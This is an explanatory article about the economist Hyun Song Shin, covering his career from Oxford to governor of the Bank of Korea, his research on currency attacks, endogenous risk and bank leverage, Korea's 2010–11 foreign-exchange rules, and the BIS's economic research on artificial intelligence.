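# Hyun Song Shin: his career, his main economic works and his part in the BIS's research on artificial intelligence

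## Who is Hyun Song Shin, and what posts has he held?

Hyun Song Shin (born in Daegu in 1959; the Korean press writes Shin Hyun-song) is a South Korean economist who has been Governor of the Bank of Korea, the country's central bank, since 21 April 2026. He taught at British and American universities for about 25 years. From May 2014 to March 2026 he was Economic Adviser of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel, Switzerland, that central banks own and use as a bank, a meeting place and a research centre.

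Economists know him mainly for his work on financial crises. He studied how a run on a currency depends on what each trader expects the others to do, and how financial firms take on more risk as asset prices rise. At the BIS he also worked on digital money and, later, on artificial intelligence, which became a subject of BIS research while he was there. How much of that research he was responsible for depends partly on which posts he held and when.

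### From Oxford to Princeton

Shin took all his degrees at Oxford. He earned a BA in philosophy, politics and economics from Magdalen College in 1985, then an MPhil (1987) and a DPhil (doctorate, 1988) in economics from Nuffield College. *SHIN Hyun Song*, from EMEAP, a forum of Asia-Pacific central banks, gives the fullest set of dates. The University of Oxford's *Department of Economics alumnus Hyun Song Shin nominated as Governor* lists the same degrees without dates.

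Shin completed his doctorate in 1988 under James Mirrlees, according to RePEc, an online index of economics research, and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Hyun Song Shin*. Mirrlees later shared the 1996 Nobel prize in economics for work on incentives when one party knows more than the other. Shin's thesis was pure theory about information and common knowledge, with an application to games. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Shin's best-known later work started from the question of what people do when they fall just short of common knowledge.

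Accounts of his first teaching job differ. EMEAP has him as a tutorial fellow at University College, Oxford; others put him at Magdalen, as a research fellow from 1988 and a tutorial fellow from 1990. After that the record is firmer. He was Professor of Economics at the University of Southampton from 1994 to 1996, then returned to Oxford as a university lecturer and a fellow of Nuffield College. In 2000 he became Professor of Finance at the London School of Economics (LSE), where he stayed, according to the ECB's *Hyun Song Shin*, a biography from the European Central Bank, until 2005. (EMEAP gives 2006, but since he started at Princeton that January the difference is a matter of weeks.)

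His subject changed along with his title, which went from economics to finance. In the late 1990s he had begun to apply the theory of knowledge to currency crises, and he also advised the Bank of England while at LSE. He chaired the editorial board of the *Review of Economic Studies*, a leading journal, from 1999 to 2003, and the British Academy elected him a fellow in 2005.

Shin held the Hughes-Rogers chair in economics at Princeton from 2006 until he left for Basel in 2014. He was already studying how banks and markets fail together when the global financial crisis broke out in his second year there. Princeton University's *Hyun Song Shin, Co-Director* lists his fields as financial institutions, risk and financial stability. It also mentions *Risk and Liquidity*, his Clarendon Lectures of 2008, and a 2009 report on the principles of financial regulation that he wrote with others.

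### A year in the Korean president's office

In December 2009 President Lee Myung-bak chose Shin as his adviser on international economic matters, and Shin spent 2010 on leave from Princeton as Senior Adviser to the president. He worked on financial stability in Korea, which brought in new rules in 2010 and 2011, and on the agenda of the G20, the group of large economies whose leaders had begun to meet during the crisis. Korea held the group's rotating presidency in 2010 and hosted its summit in Seoul on 11 and 12 November.

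His official BIS biography, *Hyun Song Shin*, credits him with "a leading role" in forming Korea's financial stability policy and in developing the G20 agenda. The ECB, EMEAP and the University of Oxford all have nearly the same sentence, apparently copied from one account. These biographies don't show how much of any particular rule was his. He did hold the post, which was his only one in government before 2026.

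### Twelve years at the BIS

The BIS dates from 1930. Its members are 63 central banks, whose countries produce about 95% of the world's output, according to Bloomingbit's *BOK Governor Rhee Elected to BIS Board*. Its Banking Department helps central banks manage their reserves, but the BIS has no customers among the general public. It also hosts committees, the best known being the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which officials from different countries agree on common standards. It does not set any country's interest rates. Any influence it has on policy comes through these committees, regular meetings of governors and research.

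The Monetary and Economic Department carries out the research, studying policy questions that matter to central banks. It also supports the committees and organises the meetings of senior central bankers. The Economic Adviser leads the bank's economics work and sits on its Executive Committee, the small group of senior managers under the General Manager. Traditionally one person was both Economic Adviser and head of the department, as the American economist Stephen Cecchetti was from 2008 to 2013.

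On 9 September 2013, the BIS Board divided the leadership of the bank's economic work between Claudio Borio and Shin, according to the BIS's *Claudio Borio appointed as Head of Monetary and Economic Department* (2013). Borio, who had been at the BIS since 1987, became head of the department that November, with primary responsibility for policy coordination, statistics and dealings with the committees. Shin became Economic Adviser and Head of Research on 1 May 2014, with primary responsibility for economic research. Both joined the Executive Committee and had five-year terms. According to Central Bank News' *Korea's Shin to become BIS adviser, Borio to head MED* (2013), it was the first such division in the bank's 83 years, and Shin was the first Economic Adviser from outside Europe and North America.

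He stayed well past the first five years. In 2019 he also served as interim head of the BIS Innovation Hub, a new unit for financial technology, when it opened. He and Borio divided the work until Borio retired at the end of 2024. Almost a year earlier, the Board had decided that Shin would remain Economic Adviser and also become head of the department from January 2025. One person had held both jobs before 2013 as well. In announcing the decision, the BIS (2024) wrote that the department had "clearly strengthened its performance" under the two men, though an employer would be expected to offer such praise when announcing a promotion.

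For more than ten of his almost twelve years in Basel, Shin led the research but not the department. He held both posts for less than fifteen months. Biographies written after 2025 tend to give only his last title, which can obscure how much of the bank's output he was responsible for. From 2014 he ran the economists' research programme, while Borio was responsible for the committees' reports and the bank's statistics until 2025. Leading the research also did not make Shin its author. BIS working papers carry the names of the economists who wrote them, and the chapters of the Annual Economic Report are published in the bank's name.

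### Governor of the Bank of Korea

By early 2026 Shin was due to leave Basel, apparently to retire. On 16 March the Board named Hélène Rey as his successor, according to the BIS's *Hélène Rey appointed as Economic Adviser* (2026). Rey, a professor at London Business School who studies financial crises and the international monetary system, received a five-year term as Economic Adviser and head of the department from 1 September 2026. Shin was to retire on 31 August.

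Six days after that announcement, President Lee Jae Myung nominated him to lead the Bank of Korea. Shin gave up his duties in Basel at once, and Frank Smets became acting head of the department, according to the BIS's *Statement on the nomination of Hyun Song Shin* (2026). Smets was one of Shin's deputies and had previously been director general of economics at the European Central Bank, as the BIS's *Frank Smets appointed as Deputy Head of the Monetary and Economic Department* (2024) records. Rey was Shin's permanent successor.

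Shin was nominated to succeed Rhee Chang-yong, whose term as Bank of Korea governor ended on 20 April, according to Central Banking's *Hyun Song Shin nominated as Bank of Korea governor*. Shin spoke of taking over "at such a critical juncture". Growth was low, household debt was high and the exchange rate was under strain. Financial News' *International Finance Expert and 'Pragmatic Hawk'* (2026) attributes his nomination to a belief that he could keep both prices and the financial system stable in those conditions. A hawk is a central banker who is more willing than most to raise interest rates to control inflation.

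Since 2014, before a Korean president can fill the post, the nominee has had to appear before a committee of the National Assembly, which then adopts a report on the hearing. At his hearing on 15 April, Shin defended the independence of monetary policy and told lawmakers that the central bank must be "the focal point of trust", as The Asia Business Daily reported in *Shin Hyun-song Emphasizes Independence of Monetary Policy* (2026). He also left room for higher interest rates, saying that he could turn to monetary policy if the conflict in the Middle East dragged on and pushed prices up further, according to Financial News' *Hyun-Song Shin* (2026).

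The committee failed to adopt its report on 17 April (The Asia Business Daily, *Adoption of Confirmation Report for Hyun-Song Shin Fails*, 2026) because of an allegation unrelated to his views on the economy. Three days later, government and opposition members adopted the report together, and the president approved the appointment the same day. The Korea Times' *Lee appoints BOK governor after parliamentary confirmation* (2026) reports that this was the first time since these hearings began that lawmakers had not adopted the report on the day of the hearing. The committee's chair, an opposition member, explained that many colleagues did not want to leave the central bank without a governor in hard times. Shin took office on 21 April.

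As governor, he also chairs the seven-member Monetary Policy Board, which votes on the country's main interest rate. He had allowed for rate rises at his hearing. Park (2026) reports, in *BOK keeps rate steady at 3%, but further hikes remain on table*, that the board raised the rate by a quarter of a percentage point in July and again in August, from 2.5% to 3%, then voted unanimously to hold it in October. On 26 November the board raised it again, to 3.25%. Inflation had eased to 2.8% by October but was still above the bank's 2% target, and the economy was growing faster than expected, helped by semiconductor exports, according to Lee (2026), in *BOK raises key rate by quarter point to 3.25%*.

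### Back in Basel, as a governor

On 11 May, three weeks after Shin took office as governor of the Bank of Korea, the BIS's Board of Directors elected him a member for three years. The Board sets the bank's strategy and supervises its management (BIS, 2026), so Shin now helped to oversee the management team he had belonged to until March. The Board has 18 seats, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hyun-Song Shin, Governor of the Bank of Korea, Appointed as Director*. Six are reserved for the governors of the founding central banks and one for the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York; the Board elects up to eleven more governors. The Bank of Korea's governor has held one of the elected seats since 2019, and Shin's election kept it with the bank, although a Bank of Korea official also cited his international reputation.

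The BIS (2026) announced a second appointment on 10 November: Shin would chair the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures for three years from 1 November. The committee writes international standards for the systems that move money between banks and settle securities trades. It is best known for a set of principles, drawn up with the international body of securities regulators, that national authorities use to supervise these systems. The committee dates from 1990 and has 28 central banks as members, according to Hong (2026), in *신현송, 첫 아시아인 CPMI 의장 선임⋯국제 금융규범 이끈다*.

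The governors who meet at the BIS choose the chair, and before Shin they had always picked someone from the United States or Europe. Im (2026), in *BOK chief becomes first Asian to chair BIS committee*, lists Fabio Panetta of the Bank of Italy and two former deputy governors of the Bank of England, Jon Cunliffe and Paul Tucker, among the earlier chairs. Rhee, Shin's predecessor in Seoul, had led another BIS committee, which monitors the global financial system. There had been talk of Shin taking over that committee in May, but the post went to Kazuo Ueda of the Bank of Japan.

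Payments fit Shin's background better, since digital money was one of his main subjects in his later years at the BIS. Hong reports that the head of the Bank of Korea's payments department told reporters the committee's programme would reflect Shin's perspective as governor and cover matters central banks are watching, including payments made by AI agents (systems that carry out a task in several steps on a user's behalf).

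## What are his main economic works, and how were they used in policy?

Long before he studied digital money, Shin worked on a problem from logic about how people can all know a fact and still be unsure whether the others know it. He developed his theory of currency attacks from this problem. His later work on market crashes and bank leverage also concerns people who react to one another. Korea, which restricted its banks' foreign-currency business in 2010 and 2011, is the clearest case of a government acting on these ideas.

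### Common knowledge and currency attacks

Shin did not invent the idea of common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits the first mathematical treatment to a 1967 report by Friedell and the first full philosophical one to David Lewis in 1969. In *Logical Structure of Common Knowledge*, published in 1993, Shin treated a person as knowing something if he or she could prove it from what he or she had observed. Someone who reasons this way can be ignorant of a fact without being aware of the gap, which the standard models ruled out. (Decades later he returned to reasoning about other people's knowledge with a logic puzzle about a birthday, which he put to a language model.)

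*Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998), the article that made his name, applied this kind of reasoning to currency pegs, which are government promises to hold a currency at a fixed exchange rate. Traders who expect a peg to fail can borrow the currency and sell it, and if enough of them do so, the government loses more by defending the peg than by abandoning it. Economists could explain such an attack as a self-fulfilling belief, but not why the belief took hold when it did, and the article started from this puzzle. Europe's system of linked exchange rates had been "ripe" for attack for at least two years before it broke in the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year.

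In a simplified version of their model, a currency peg has strength s and falls if the share of traders attacking it is at least s. Attacking costs a trader c and pays 1 if the peg falls. Suppose s is 0.5 and c is 0.4, and both numbers are common knowledge. If each trader expects the others to attack, attacking brings 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so everyone attacks and the peg falls. If each expects the others to stay out, a lone attacker would lose 0.4, so nobody attacks and the peg holds. Both outcomes are possible for any s between 0 and 1, and the theory does not predict which will occur.

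Now suppose that each trader sees s with a small private error and has no other information, a setup economists call a global game. Each trader attacks if their reading is below some cut-off. Let s* be the strength at which the peg only just falls. At that strength, the share of traders with readings below the cut-off must be exactly s*. A trader whose reading is exactly at the cut-off is indifferent between attacking and staying out, so their chance of success must equal the cost, c. If all errors within a fixed range are equally likely, that chance is 1 − s*. So 1 − s* = c, and the peg falls when s is below 1 − c. At a cost of 0.4, the threshold is 0.6, so a peg of strength 0.5 falls and one of strength 0.7 holds, however small the errors are.

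Morris and Shin explain why tiny errors matter so much by counting levels of knowledge. Suppose readings can be off by at most 0.01 and every trader reads 0.5. Each trader knows that s is above zero, meaning that the peg could survive if nobody attacked. To know that everyone else knows this, a trader must also allow for the others' errors, which reduces the margin above zero by another 0.02. Each further level reduces it by 0.02 more, and after 25 levels the margin is gone. It is therefore never common knowledge that the peg is viable, and doubts about other people's doubts can make it collapse even when every trader thinks it sound.

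This made the model useful to policymakers. Raising the cost of an attack from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5, so a peg of 0.55 that would have fallen now holds. Morris and Shin also argued for prominent public announcements, which let everyone see that everyone else has heard the news. They attributed the effect of the Clinton administration's $40 billion rescue package for Mexico more to its publicity than to its size.

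They wrongly concluded that direct controls on capital do little to prevent attacks when traders are well informed. Heinemann (2000), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, a comment on the article, traced this to an error in a proof. The original formula gave the trader at the cut-off a one-half chance of success, which is right only if an attack needs exactly half of the traders. The correct chance is one minus the share needed, as in the simplified case above. Controls that raise this share therefore do protect a peg, even when everyone is well informed. The error did not affect the main result, that there is a single threshold, and Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, extended that result to a broader class of probability distributions.

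A more serious objection concerns the assumption that traders have only their private readings. If the central bank credibly announces that s lies between 0.5 and 0.7, everyone knows that a full attack would succeed and a lone attack would fail, so both outcomes are possible again. Market prices can also provide public information. In "Crises and Prices" (2006), George-Marios Angeletos and Iván Werning let traders watch an asset price that reflects what all of them privately know. As private errors shrink, the error in the price shrinks faster. In their main example, halving the typical private error cuts the typical error in the price to a quarter. When private errors are small enough, the price outweighs private information, and several outcomes are possible under the same conditions in which Morris and Shin had found only one. The threshold therefore applies best to markets in which private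 information outweighs public information, and it is a doubtful guide to a currency that trades all day at a price everyone can see.

Morris and Shin's "Social Value of Public Information" (2002) started a second argument over their work by concluding that more precise public information can leave society worse off. It describes people who want to be right about the economy and also close to what others choose. A public signal helps with both aims, so people give it more weight than its accuracy deserves, and any error in it spreads to everyone. Lars Svensson, a Swedish economist and later a central banker, replied in 2006 that more precision does harm only if the public signal's error variance is more than eight times that of private information, which he thought unlikely for a central bank. Morris and Shin, writing with Hui Tong, answered that the harm can occur under a wider range of conditions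 if people's private signals share some errors. Svensson's threshold seems a better guide to the practical danger from a well-staffed central bank, but the warning that people may overreact to its words doesn't depend on that threshold.

### Endogenous risk

In the currency model, the facts about the economy are given and traders only guess at them. Shin's work with Jon Danielsson, a colleague at LSE, dealt with markets in which traders' own reactions create the danger. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) defines the term as the risk from shocks "generated and amplified within the system". Its main illustration is London's Millennium Bridge, which Shin used again in his book *Risk and Liquidity* (2010).

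The footbridge opened on 10 June 2000 and began to sway violently almost at once. A walker pushes slightly to the left and right with each pair of steps, and in a crowd walking at random these pushes should cancel out. But when the bridge moved, everyone on it shifted their weight at the same moment to keep their balance, which pushed it further. In later tests, the engineers found that the movement grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, then grew sharply when ten more were added. The chance of a thousand people falling into step by accident is close to zero, but Danielsson and Shin put it close to one when the bridge is moving.

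The financial counterpart is a rule that makes many firms sell when prices fall. Banks commonly measure danger by value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. When prices drop and the estimate rises, a bank sells to get back under its limit. If other banks hold similar assets and use similar models, they sell too, prices drop again and the estimates rise further. Danielsson and Shin compared the usual risk models to roulette, where no bet affects the wheel, and argued that a market in crisis is closer to poker. (BIS research later applied the same reasoning to financial firms that rely on the same AI models.)

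Danielsson and Shin's best-documented case is the stock market crash of October 1987. Funds worth around $100 billion, about 3% of the market's value, were following "portfolio insurance", a trading rule that limits losses by selling shares as prices fall. The market fell by about 10% in the three days before the weekend. Under the rule, funds should have sold about $12 billion of shares over those days, but they had sold only about $4 billion, which left about $8 billion still to sell when trading opened on Monday 19 October. Danielsson and Shin acknowledged that traders had long known that falling prices can cause further falls. They added a criticism of regulation that checks each institution separately, as if its sales had no effect on the others.

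They had already put that criticism to the regulators. When the Basel Committee was revising its rules on how much capital banks must hold, in the Basel II package, Shin was one of seven economists and risk specialists who replied to its request for comments. In *An Academic Response to Basel II*, Danielsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001) warned that value-at-risk rules could "induce crashes when they would not otherwise occur". They also objected to the reliance on credit rating agencies and expected the proposals to amplify booms and busts. Policymakers mostly did not take this advice at the time, and the committee went ahead with risk-based capital rules.

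### The leverage cycle

Endogenous risk explains how selling spreads, but not how firms come to hold so many assets. Shin studied this second question with Tobias Adrian, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, using data on leverage (a firm's total assets divided by its own capital).

A bank with assets of 100, of which 90 is borrowed and 10 is its own capital, has leverage of 10. If asset prices rise by 1%, its assets are worth 101, its capital is 11 and its leverage falls to about 9.2. To bring leverage back to 10, the bank must own assets of 110, so it borrows 9 and buys 9 more. If those assets then lose 1, they are worth 109 and capital is back at 10, so the bank must sell 9. It has bought after a rise and sold after a fall, which is the opposite of what steadies a market. If many banks do this together, their purchases push prices up further, which raises their capital and leads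 them to buy again.

That example is the mild case, in which leverage stays constant. In *Liquidity and leverage*, Adrian and Shin (2010) found that leverage at the big American investment banks was "strongly procyclical", rising when their balance sheets grew and falling when they shrank. In the example, a bank that let its leverage rise to 10.5 after the price increase would buy 14.5 instead of 9. Household leverage, by contrast, fell as asset values rose, as one would expect if people do not adjust their borrowing whenever the price of their house changes.

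Value at risk is one possible explanation. If a bank keeps just enough capital to cover its value at risk, and that is 10% of its assets, its leverage is 10. In a calm market the measured risk might drop to 8%, and the same rule allows leverage of 12.5. Banks therefore borrow more in calm periods without anyone deciding to be reckless. In later work, Adrian and Shin found that the risk figures the banks disclosed helped explain changes in their leverage.

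They also found that changes in dealers' repos (short-term loans secured on securities) forecast changes in the VIX, an index of how much investors expect American share prices to swing. This makes the size of dealers' balance sheets a useful warning sign, but it does not show whether borrowing drives market risk or dealers react early to risks they foresee.

### Korea's cap and levy

Shin had a chance to act on this reasoning during his year as adviser to Korea's president. Korean exporters, especially shipbuilders, expected to be paid in dollars years later and sold those dollars to banks in advance at a fixed exchange rate. The banks hedged by borrowing dollars, often for short periods. In 2008 foreign lenders stopped renewing the loans and Korea ran short of dollars, even though the exporters still expected their future income.

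The government responded with macroprudential policy, which consists of rules meant to keep the whole financial system stable, not just each bank. From October 2010 it capped foreign-exchange derivatives positions at 50% of capital for Korean banks and 250% for branches of foreign banks. It tightened the caps to 40% and 200% in 2011, then to 30% and 150% by the start of 2013. In August 2011 it added a yearly levy on banks' non-core foreign-currency debt, which is roughly their foreign-currency borrowing other than deposits. The rate was 0.2% on debt of up to one year, 0.1% up to three years, 0.05% up to five and 0.02% beyond that, so the rate was highest on the debt that could be withdrawn soonest. The package also included a tax on foreigners' income from Korean bonds.

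| Measure | Start | Initial rate or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on foreign-exchange derivatives | October 2010 | 50% of capital (Korean banks), 250% (foreign branches) |
| Levy on non-core foreign-currency debt | August 2011 | 0.2% a year on the shortest debt, 0.02% on the longest |

Shin seems to have been one of the designers of the three measures, though his share of the work is harder to establish than the newspapers suggest, and his official biographies do not settle it. Asia Business Daily's *'Pragmatic Hawk' Shin Hyun Song Tapped as Korea's Economic Saviour* gives him a leading role in designing all three and in persuading the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that they did not break Korea's commitments on open capital markets. The best witness is Sohn Byungdoo, who worked with him on the rules and later chaired the Korea Exchange. Sohn told Kim (2026), a Reuters reporter, that Shin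 "played a pivotal role" in restoring calm. Shin's influence is clearest in the levy, which closely follows his research. He argued that banks fund the last stage of a boom with borrowing other than ordinary deposits, and in January 2011 he won a *Financial Times* essay contest with a proposal for a worldwide tax on such borrowing.

Later researchers mostly found that the rules worked as intended but had side effects. Valentina Bruno and Shin reported in 2014 that capital flows into Korea became less sensitive to global conditions than flows into comparable countries. Shin was evaluating his own policy, so work by others counts for more. In a 2021 article, Toni Ahnert, Kristin Forbes and colleagues studied similar rules in 48 countries. They found that banks borrowed less in foreign currency, but companies made up part of the difference by issuing foreign-currency bonds, which moved some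 of the risk to firms that may be worse at managing it. Hyeyoon Jung, an economist at the New York Fed, studied the Korean cap and found that banks constrained by it sold less protection against currency swings. Exporters that had relied heavily on that protection then exported substantially less.

As governor, Shin wants foreigners to use the won more, through round-the-clock trading and a way to settle won payments offshore. Kim notes this may mean easing limits on offshore trading, and describes him as unwinding defences he helped to build.

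### Did he predict the 2008 crisis?

News reports on Shin's nomination often credited him with predicting the 2008 crisis. BusinessWorld (2026) called him "best known for predicting" it, and Kim wrote that he had warned of it well before it hit. The Asia Business Daily reported that he attracted attention by predicting the crisis at the IMF's annual meeting in September 2006. In another article, the newspaper reported that he named excessive subprime lending, meaning mortgages to borrowers with weak credit, as a key cause.

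His work from before the crisis supports part of this. In 2001 Danielsson and colleagues warned that regulators were underestimating the likelihood of a systemic crisis and might grow complacent. The paper on endogenous risk, with its account of forced selling, dates from September 2002. Both describe mechanisms that did great damage in 2008, but neither predicts when a crisis would come or that American mortgages would start it.

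In August 2005, at the Jackson Hole symposium, the yearly meeting of central bankers in Wyoming, Shin discussed Raghuram Rajan's *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005), the paper people usually cite as the warning that went unheeded. Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, argued that modern finance might have left economies more exposed to turmoil that starts in the financial sector. Shin, who had given Rajan comments on the paper, took the worry seriously in his published commentary and supported it with his own argument about feedback in markets. The main warning was Rajan's, but Shin was on the right side of a debate in which much of the audience was sceptical.

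Adrian and Shin finished the first version of their leverage paper in June 2007 and presented it that month at a BIS conference under the title "Liquidity and Financial Cycles". The paper was impressively timed, since money markets seized up in August, though subprime lenders were already failing by June.

The IMF speech of September 2006 is the least well-supported part of the story. The Asia Business Daily gives no title, text or quotation for it. Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, gave a famous warning about an American housing bust at the IMF that month, and someone may have confused the two. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Early Analysis and Diagnosis of Factors Leading to the Crisis*, a short review of warnings given through the end of 2006, lists Roubini, Rajan and Shin's later BIS colleague Claudio Borio, but not Shin. The review is selective, so his absence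 doesn't prove that he gave no warning, but the evaluators would have had good reason to include a forecast of the crisis made at the IMF's own annual meeting.

Edaily's *신현송 총재, 금융안정 위험 재차 경고…"바늘로 풍선 터뜨리게 될라"* (2026) credits Shin with warning before the crisis about excessive leverage and the links between banks, and his papers of 2001, 2002 and 2007 support this milder claim. He explained in advance how a crisis of that kind would spread, which is rarer and probably more useful than correctly guessing the date, but he did not predict what happened in 2008.

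## How did AI become part of the BIS's research under Shin?

Artificial intelligence entered the BIS's research through its work on lending. By 2019 large technology companies, or "big techs", had begun to offer payments, savings products and small loans to people who bought and sold on their websites, and the BIS covered them in a chapter of that year's Annual Economic Report. Shin introduced the chapter in a video and a podcast, then in a speech, *Big tech in finance* (Shin, 2019), at the bank's annual general meeting on 30 June.

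### From loan applicants to language models

Before lending to a small shop, a bank usually asks for accounts and collateral, such as a building. A company that runs the website where the shop sells its goods can already see its sales. Ant Financial, an affiliate of the Chinese company Alibaba, and the Latin American marketplace Mercado Libre claimed to use more than 1,000 data series on each loan applicant, according to the BIS's *Big tech in finance* (2019). BIS researchers had found that credit scores based on such data worked better for small vendors than models based on credit bureau ratings. But nobody had yet tested the scores through a full business cycle, and the comparison left out what a bank learns from knowing its customers.

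Shin was one of five authors of a working paper behind this chapter, Frost, Gambacorta and colleagues (2019), *BigTech and the changing structure of financial intermediation*. The study that dealt directly with machine learning in credit scoring was by Leonardo Gambacorta, a BIS economist, and three others. (Machine learning is a group of techniques for finding patterns in data and using them to predict.)

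In the same year the bank opened its Innovation Hub, which builds and tests financial technology with central banks. Shin was its first head, on an interim basis, and had belonged to the management team that developed it, according to his BIS biography. The Hub's later AI projects came under other leadership. In one of them, Project Aurora, Hub staff trained several machine learning models to spot money laundering in artificial payments data. The models did better than the fixed rules that most countries' authorities rely on, and better still when they could use data from many banks or several countries at once.

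Meanwhile, BIS economists were studying how central banks themselves used these methods. Sebastian Doerr and colleagues reviewed the subject in 2021, and Doerr, Gambacorta and two others published a short paper on AI in central banking in January 2024. That month, fourteen months after ChatGPT's public release, Shin and his colleague Fernando Perez-Cruz published their first test of a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language.

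### The 2024 chapter

The BIS released its special chapter on AI on 25 June 2024, five days before the rest of that year's Annual Economic Report. In the press release, the BIS's *Central banks must prepare for AI's profound impact on economy* (2024), Shin said that richer and faster data "could help central banks predict and steer the economy better". He presented the chapter to the annual general meeting on 30 June. The published summary of his speech, Shin (2024), *Artificial Intelligence and the economy*, follows the chapter closely but includes a note that the views are his own, while the chapter presents the bank's views.

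The BIS's *Artificial intelligence and the economy* (2024) describes two roles for central banks. As observers, they need to know how AI affects jobs, spending and prices, because their task is to keep prices and the financial system stable. As users, they could have an LLM estimate the current state of the economy from company reports and news, weeks before official statistics appear, and use other models to search payments or market data for signs of trouble.

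The BIS was more cautious about using AI to predict financial crises. Machine learning needs many examples, and crises are rare and differ from one another. Artificial data would probably not solve this problem, since whoever generates the data must already understand the process behind crises. The BIS therefore wanted experts to interpret the models' warnings.

The BIS argued that AI could threaten financial stability because it expected only a handful of companies to supply the models. A company must spend heavily on computers, staff and data before it has anything to sell, but adding more data afterwards costs it very little. Companies with the most data can train better models, which attract more users, who generate more data. The BIS called this "data gravity". A failure or cyber attack at one supplier could then disrupt many banks at the same time.

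Similar models are dangerous even when they all work, because many firms using the same few algorithms, trained on the same data, may all try to sell the same assets at once. This is the endogenous risk that Danielsson and Shin described in 2002. AI makes trading faster and may make decisions that no person checks. The BIS had little direct evidence that AI had caused such a sale. It cited research on petrol stations, where some pricing software had learned to keep prices high without any agreement between the owners. It also cited work suggesting that traders who choose their models carefully can still destabilise a market. The argument is plausible mainly because older and simpler trading rules have had this effect, as in October 1987.

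Central banks face the same dependence when they buy AI. An outside model is cheaper at first, but its workings are less transparent and the supplier may become hard to replace. A central bank that builds its own model has to pay for computing power and data scientists, and private companies can usually offer data scientists higher salaries. The BIS proposed a "community of practice" in which central banks would share knowledge, code and models that they had adapted to their field. They could also buy commercial data jointly and work on a model together without exchanging confidential data. The BIS exists to host this kind of cooperation, so the proposal suited its own interests, but small central banks probably have the most to gain from it.

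In the chapter, the BIS wrote that AI was "not yet able to perform tasks that require logical reasoning and judgment", based partly on the Perez-Cruz and Shin test. It said AI's long-run economic effect would depend on whether this changed. By 2026 it had. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, cites OpenAI's apparent resolution of the Navier-Stokes problem as one example of AI speeding up research. The problem concerns the mathematics of fluids and had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000.

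### Would AI raise or lower inflation?

The chapter's most practical question for central banks was how AI would affect prices. The answer came from an April 2024 working paper, *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*. Shin was not among its four authors, the BIS economists Iñaki Aldasoro, Doerr, Gambacorta and Daniel Rees.

They first estimated how exposed each American industry is to AI, using an index from earlier research. For that index, survey respondents had judged whether each of ten AI applications, such as translation or image recognition, could help with each of 52 abilities that people use at work. An occupation's score depends on the abilities it needs, and an industry's score depends on its workers' occupations. In their slides on the paper, finance and insurance rank near the top, and farming and transport near the bottom. The index does not distinguish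 between work that AI makes easier and work that it takes over.

The economists then put these scores into a model of the American economy. In the model, households work, spend and save; industries sell to one another and to consumers; and a central bank adjusts its interest rate as inflation changes. AI raises productivity growth in every industry for ten years, by an amount that depends on the industry's score.

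In *Discussion*, her comments on the paper at a conference in Madrid, Elfsbacka-Schmöller (2024) put the assumed boost at 1.5 percentage points a year and the long-run gain in GDP at 35%. Ten years of 1.5% growth compound to only about 16%, so the rest presumably comes from the investment that higher productivity encourages and from industries selling each other cheaper inputs. Because of these links between industries, an industry's exposure to AI is a poor predictor of how much it eventually grows, and demand from the rest of the economy matters more. The same overall rise in productivity increases output twice as much if it occurs in industries that make consumer goods rather than investment goods.

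Some invented numbers help explain the argument about inflation. Suppose an economy can produce 100 this year, and AI raises that to 101, with further gains every year for a decade.

If households don't foresee the later gains, they spend only a little more, say 100.5. Firms can now make more than they can sell at current prices, so inflation falls and the central bank cuts its interest rate. Over time, wages rise, firms invest to use the new technology, and spending grows until it strains the economy's capacity to produce. Inflation then rises moderately, and the central bank has to raise its rate above its starting level.

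If households do foresee the gains, they feel richer at once and might spend 102. The economy cannot yet produce that much, so inflation rises immediately. Households also save less, which leaves less for investment and slows output growth at first. In both cases the economy ends up larger and demand grows with it. Households' and firms' expectations affect when inflation comes, but have little effect on where the economy ends up.

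The working paper's summary calls the effect on inflation "uncertain", but in the chapter the BIS thought the first case more likely, because earlier technologies of this breadth, such as electricity, had held prices down at first. It added that this phase would last longer if workers who lost their jobs lacked the skills for new ones, since people without work spend less. Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024) made the same points that July in *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation*, a policy brief written with Gaston Gelos, a deputy head of the department.

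Elfsbacka-Schmöller, an economist at the European Central Bank and the Bank of Finland, thought the job losses might change the result altogether. If AI replaces people on a large scale, wages and spending could stay weak for years, and central banks would struggle to raise inflation to their targets. She also called the productivity assumption "ad hoc" and asked for other scenarios, since the inflation results depend on it. Finally, she objected that the model raises the level of output once, whereas a technology that keeps producing new inventions would permanently raise growth and interest rates. The choice of a single productivity path does seem the weakest part of the paper, since the authors took it from forecasts that disagreed widely.

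### Staff research after the chapter

BIS economists had better evidence about individual workers than about whole economies. In September 2023, Ant Group (formerly Ant Financial) gave some of its programmers an AI coding assistant, and Gambacorta, Rees and two co-authors compared 335 of them with 884 who did not have it. In a talk in Hong Kong, *Artificial Intelligence and the economy*, Gambacorta (2025) reported that programmers with the assistant produced over 50% more lines of code over six weeks. The assistant's suggestions explained only 11 to 18 percentage points of the increase. The researchers attributed most of the rest to programmers writing more code themselves in the time the assistant saved them.

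The programmers who benefited had less than a year's experience. Senior programmers accepted the assistant's suggestions about as often as juniors did, but asked for them less often. The company had not assigned the assistant at random, so the researchers matched similar programmers in the two groups before comparing them. A larger problem is that the study counted lines of code, which doesn't show whether the code was better, and six weeks was too short to find out.

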